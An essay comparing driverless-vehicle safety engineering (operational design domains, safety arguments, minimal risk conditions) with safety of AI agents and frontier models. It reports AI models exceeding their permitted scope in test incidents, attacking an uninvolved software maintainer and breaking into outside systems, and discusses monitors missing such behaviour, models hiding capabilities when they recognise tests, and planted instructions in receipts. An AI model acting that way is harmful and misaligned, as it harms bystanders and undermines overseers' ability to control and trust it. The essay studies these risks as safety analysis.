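A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) produced a similar case in July. Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, but it tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. The model had internet access and ran without the usual safeguards. It took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

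Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this incident in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person. They then either asked the model about the attack or let it continue. With about four additions, the model answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when allowed to continue with all 16, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

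Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behavior.

So better self-knowledge alone would not have been enough. In Nolte and colleagues' scheme, an assessment removes actions from the available set before the vehicle chooses one. Nothing forced these agents to base their choices on their assessments, so the model could answer a question correctly and then act without regard to its answer.

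Both cases come from security exercises, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. In 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer Claude models suspected more often that someone was testing their conduct, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

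### Stopping halfway

When a vehicle can't continue safely, it has to stop somewhere. For the roadworks vehicle, stopping was safe in every planned scenario, because it was slow and worked in a limited area. Nolte and colleagues warned in 2017 that a safe state is much harder to define for vehicles that do more.

Regulations require a driverless car to reach a "minimal risk condition", usually a standstill. In *Automated vehicles*, Kröger and Brettin (2026), the latter from Maurer's institute, point out that even the least risky state available may be unacceptable. If a car stops in a motorway lane in fast traffic, a remote operator may have to choose between leaving it there and moving it with faulty equipment, even though neither is acceptable. In the formula, the admissible set is then empty. The operator also gets most of the information from the vehicle that has just failed, and current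 rules leave the next steps largely unspecified. Kröger and Brettin suggest restricting the ODD so that a car drives only where it could also stop at an acceptable risk.

Stopping an agent mid-task can cause harm even though, unlike a moving vehicle, it has no momentum. If an agent changing a customer's flight stops after cancelling the old ticket but before buying the new one, the customer has no seat. Kröger and Brettin's suggestion would mean ordering the steps so that the agent secures the new seat before giving up the old one, copies data before changing it, and asks a person before any step that nobody can undo. If no order leaves an acceptable state at every pause, perhaps the agent should not start without supervision. Whoever takes over also needs to know what has happened so far, preferably from the booking system's records and not only from the agent's own summary.

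An agent also needs a permitted way to give up. In one of the four incidents in Anthropic's September assessment, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic has examined this incident less closely than the other three.

Sending the agent a message is also not a dependable way to stop it. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident with a reminder of which systems were in scope, the model stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder came right before its next action, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier. Withdrawing the agent's credentials or network access would not depend on how it interprets a message.

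### Monitors outside the model

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it studied in depth. The monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. The classifiers in its coding product would have blocked two of the three. A monitor that reviews the model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because, based on that reasoning, it treated everything as simulated.

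A monitor outside the agent can still depend on the agent's account of events, so it is more useful if it has its own evidence. For example, ordinary software can check a test machine's internet access without relying on the model. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, and AISI concludes that test environments must prevent harm even when models behave unexpectedly.

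The same approach could work for capabilities. A company could record how often an agent's work on each type of task is correct, and use that record rather than the agent's own prediction to decide which tasks the agent may do alone. This would be a rough version of the ability graph. It would be weakest for new kinds of task, which have no record yet.

Other limits are harder to check automatically. Software can block every connection outside a test network, but it can't easily determine whether an email would mislead its recipient. A second language model might be able to judge that. The fresh copies of Mythos 5 judged the evidence much better than the copy working on the task, which suggests giving such a monitor the evidence without the agent's reasoning. However, Anthropic's comparison did not measure how often the fresh copies would mistake a simulation for the real world, and a monitor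 that raised too many false alarms would make the agent useless.

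## Learned components and the safety argument

A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data and which people have not fully specified. Examples include the network that finds pedestrians in a car's camera images and a language model that monitors another one. In *What's Really Different with AI?*, a position paper by Maurer's group and engineers from industry, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the difficulty of showing that a driverless vehicle is safe comes from sources other than its learned components.

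### What is specific to learned components

Even if engineers wrote all of a car's software by hand, they couldn't list every situation the car would meet. Its sensors would still be noisy and other road users unpredictable. The engineers would still have to decide what safe behaviour is, write down their assumptions about the road, and watch the fleet for signs that those assumptions were wrong. All of this comes from the open context and affects any system that works in one.

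The problems that come from training are narrower:

- Opacity: a model can have up to trillions of interacting parameters, so engineers can't follow how it gets from an input to an output. They can inspect the structure of conventional software, but this tells them little about a large network.
- Sensitivity to small changes: networks can approximate almost any relation between inputs and outputs because they are highly nonlinear. For the same reason, a slight change in an image can change the result a lot.
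- Dependence on data: engineers have to show that the training data has the right labels, a suitable mix of cases and enough coverage.

The last of these overlaps with the open context. Which situations the data should cover depends on the world, and people who write rules by hand face the same question. Only learned components raise the further question of whether a given dataset covers those situations.

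The distinction also depends on what counts as AI. Under the EU's AI Act, almost any complicated rule-based program could qualify. Nolte and colleagues prefer the definition in ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, which covers models that make predictions or inferences "without being completely defined by human knowledge".

Philip Koopman, an American researcher on vehicle safety, puts more emphasis on the training. In a 2024 talk that Nolte and colleagues cite, he said machine learning "breaks the Vee". The Vee is a V-shaped diagram of the usual engineering process, in which engineers work down from requirements through design to code, and then back up, testing each level against its specification. Careful work on the way down gives them reason to expect a safe system before the tests begin. Nobody specifies the inner workings of a trained network in this way, so engineers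 have to rely more on the tests.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose a safe system always passes the tests and an unsafe one passes 10% of the time. Engineers who were 95% confident beforehand that the system was safe can be 99.5% confident after it passes. If they started at 50%, a pass raises their confidence to only 91%.

Nolte and colleagues accept that machine learning weakens this prior confidence, but they think the open context does too. Developers who write careful rules for a world they have misunderstood have less reason for confidence than they believe.

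### A pedestrian between parked cars

Their hypothetical case study is close to the problem of the parked motorhomes. An automated car drives along a straight city street with parking lanes, and a pedestrian is about to step out between two parked vehicles. The analysis then proceeds as follows:

1. The car must obey the traffic code and pose less risk than human drivers do in comparable conditions.
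2. In this scenario, the dangerous behaviour would be to follow the lane at a speed that leaves no time to brake. The safety goal is to prevent collisions with vulnerable road users.
3. The car can't predict what a hidden pedestrian will do. The underlying cause is a gap in the specification, which never mentioned hidden areas that might contain people.
4. Developers therefore add hidden areas to the car's model of the world. They also require a new capability: responding to hidden road users. An industry list already had "responding to vulnerable road users", without the word "hidden".
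5. If trained models handle perception and decisions, the training data must contain labelled hidden areas.

AI first comes up in the fifth step. The first four steps would be the same for a car with hand-written software. Engineers who started with the network might never have noticed the gap in the specification.

The case supports Nolte and colleagues' view, though they chose it as an illustration. It also suggests that a learned component makes the repair harder. In hand-written software, engineers can add a rule about hidden areas and check that the rule is there. With a network, they add labelled examples, retrain it and then have to find out what it has learned. It might slow down for parked vans but not for the gaps between small cars.

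### The missing pass mark

The fifth step still doesn't specify how often the network may miss a hidden area. Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers should have requirements for the whole vehicle before AI safety work starts, but the specification gives no method for turning them into a required score for the network. Nolte and colleagues regard this as unsolved. They suggest capabilities could provide the link, since each has a required performance, and call for more research. Nobody has settled on good safety measures for the whole vehicle either.

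The driverless van at the pedestrian crossing could fail in at most about 1 in 270 cases. Suppose its network misses a pedestrian in one image out of ten, and the van takes ten images as it approaches. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the person in every image is one in ten billion. But if they all come from low sun, which dazzles the camera throughout one approach in ten, the chance is one in ten. The network's miss rate per image is the same in both cases, but in the second the van falls far short of its target. Distance also matters, since a miss at 60 metres may do no harm.

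The paper leaves out systems that learn unsupervised during operation, which Nolte and colleagues call "a whole additional category of challenges". Agents that keep notes from one task to the next can raise a milder version of this problem, because their behaviour can change after testing even though nobody has retrained the model.

### Claims, assumptions and evidence

Evidence about a learned component has to fit into a safety argument for the whole system. A safety argument is a structured case, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. Developers break a claim about the system into smaller claims until evidence, such as a test report, can support each one. They also record the assumptions on which the claims depend.

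*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of driverless trucks that travel between logistics centres. Their operational design domain (ODD) includes motorways and slip roads and excludes heavy snow. The main claim is that a truck poses no unreasonable risk when it leaves its ODD. This depends on three smaller claims: the truck determines the road type and snowfall correctly, it uses this information to recognise that it has left its ODD, and it then carries out a manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition.

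In the example, the developers start with a general template that lacks the third claim, so a truck that recognised heavy snow perfectly but kept driving would satisfy the template. The developers add the claim for this truck, and they should also correct the template for later projects.

Loba and colleagues want developers to write the safety argument alongside the system from the earliest stage. In their experience, many people in the car industry leave it until the end and assemble it from existing documents. The available evidence then tends to shape the argument, a bias that has contributed to serious incidents in aviation.

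After release, developers monitor indicators tied to particular claims. For the snowfall claim, the indicator could be how often trucks fail to detect heavy snow. Counting these failures would require an independent record of the weather. If the figure exceeds its threshold, the developers look for the cause. They may find that they set the threshold badly and adjust it. If the trucks do miss too much snow, the developers may have to change the sensors or restrict the ODD, and then revise the argument. New laws and accidents can also prompt a revision.

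This is a proposal for a process, with one small example. Loba and colleagues have no data on whether it makes vehicles safer.

### An operational design domain for an agent

A safety argument needs a stated context, and a general-purpose agent has no single ODD because people choose its tasks after release. A company can still define an ODD for one deployment. By analogy with road type, weather and speed, it could specify the agent's tools, permissions, data, users and length of task. Here is how that might look for an agent that checks travel expenses at one company:

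| | Limit | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Read claims and receipts, look up exchange rates, approve a claim or pass it to a person | The company connects no other tools |
| Permissions | Approve up to €200 per claim, with no access to bank details | Payment software |
| Data | Legible, genuine receipts in English or German | Mostly the agent's own judgement |
| Users | The company's employees | Login system |
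| Length of task | One claim, at most 30 steps, no notes kept afterwards | Software that counts steps and clears the memory |

These limits are in one respect easier to enforce than a vehicle's, because ordinary software can enforce four of the five, whereas a truck has to perceive that it is snowing. The data is harder to limit. Even this narrow agent works in an open context, because a stranger may have written the text on a receipt, and that text may include an instruction to approve the claim.

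Suppose the agent approves 1,000 claims a month and gets 1% of them wrong. The company then loses at most €2,000 a month, which it can compare with the cost of having people check every claim. If the payment software also caps approvals at 1,000 a month, the monthly loss can't exceed €200,000 even if every approval is wrong.

The 1% error rate is an assumption, so it needs an indicator. A person could recheck 100 randomly chosen approvals each month and investigate if four or more were wrong. If the error rate rose to 5%, each monthly check would have about a 75% chance of detecting it. If the rate stayed at 1%, false alarms would occur about once every four or five years. A smaller rise, say to 2%, would usually go unnoticed for some time.

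This seems a reasonable safety argument, at least for wrong payments. It no longer holds if the company gives the agent a web browser, because the agent could then send receipts to outsiders or buy things.

For systems that rely on learned components for perception, Bloomfield and Rushby, in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), discuss small operating domains, or "micro-ODDs", as one way to reduce the trust placed in those components. They also want simpler, better understood parts to guard the learned ones. Small domains are hard to combine to cover a general-purpose agent, because useful tasks cross their boundaries. Two tools can be harmless separately but dangerous together, such as one that reads confidential files and one that sends emails, and 20 tools form 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. A company could write safety arguments for the combinations it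 needs most and block the others, but it would then have several narrow agents instead of a general-purpose one.

### Safety in use and safety of the model

AI companies mostly assess a general-purpose model before anyone has chosen a use for it. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this upstream safety. Downstream safety, the traditional kind, assesses a system in its context of use. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on its force because it touches frail people. In a factory, the most important measure may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before maintenance staff come near.

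Car makers can assess a component that has no fixed use, but McDermid and colleagues have found this difficult even for an electric motor. The motor might drive one wheel or a whole axle, and analysing every possible arrangement is harder than analysing one design. A general-purpose AI model has far more possible uses than a motor.

The two approaches also produce figures that are hard to compare. In upstream tests, attempts to get around a model's safeguards can succeed tens of percent of the time, while traditional targets may allow at most one unsafe failure in a million operations. McDermid and colleagues point out that the acceptable success rate depends on the context. The company might be able to tolerate planted instructions fooling the expenses agent 10% of the time, but it could not tolerate that rate for an agent able to empty its bank account.

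Upstream work is still necessary, because some dangers, such as help with making a biological weapon, aren't specific to one deployment. McDermid and colleagues compare such dangers to an aircraft engine that bursts and cuts power, hydraulic and fuel lines, spreading the damage well beyond the engine. They would like model developers to share what they know about how a model fails, so that deployers can work out what those failures would mean in their own setting. How to do this systematically is still a research question. They also warn that two models trained on the same data are likely to share weaknesses, so a monitor may fail in the same situation as the agent it watches.

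### Safety cases for frontier models

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases, another name for safety arguments, in their safety policies. McDermid and colleagues describe an influential scheme with four kinds of argument: that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that it would behave well even if it could cause one, or that a trustworthy AI adviser considers it safe. They find the last especially doubtful because of the shared weaknesses.

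In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that such safety cases usually justify a release after the fact. Aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, and a lack of crashes in testing is only part of the evidence. By the same standard, an AI developer should record hazards from the start, explain what it did about each one during and after training, and name someone who accepts the residual risk.

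Loba and colleagues make much the same complaint about the car industry, and it seems fair. But it is harder to act on for a large model. Engineers can often calculate how a change to an engine part will affect its strength, but they may have to run tests to find out how a change to the training data affects a model. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many of the quantitative methods in safety engineering to work poorly for such systems.

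The criticism also fits some recent work less well. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight main claims about misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. One supporting claim is about whether training could have produced severe misalignment. However, the first main claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which is an argument from inability.

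In October, the independent evaluation organisation METR reviewed this part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on the report's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but made no redactions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sums up that METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

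Anthropic's first claim depends on limited capability, which can be a good safety argument. The unmanned roadworks vehicle was safer because it moved at no more than 12 km/h. But its engineers chose that limit and could check it, and new software does not have to raise it. Nobody chose the limits of a language model in this way, and developers try to overcome them with each new version. Developers therefore have to make the argument from inability again for every model, and at some point it will be false.

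It may also be hard to tell when that point has come. In June, METR (2026) tried Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to the model's capabilities. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but for this judgement it had to rely partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. Anthropic acknowledges in its own report that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that recognises a test might hide what it can do.

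The time available is getting shorter. *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (ABC News, November 2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, an argument from inability that would have lasted a year at the old pace might last six months. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the separate risk that AI automates AI research, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

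In Loba and colleagues' scheme, "the model can't do this" would be an assumption with its own indicator, and developers would decide in advance what to do when it stopped being true. Once the model gained the ability, they would have to rely on safeguards or on its good behaviour. The safeguards may not yet be strong enough. Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that catastrophic harm would be mitigated if a model were pervasively misaligned and nobody knew.
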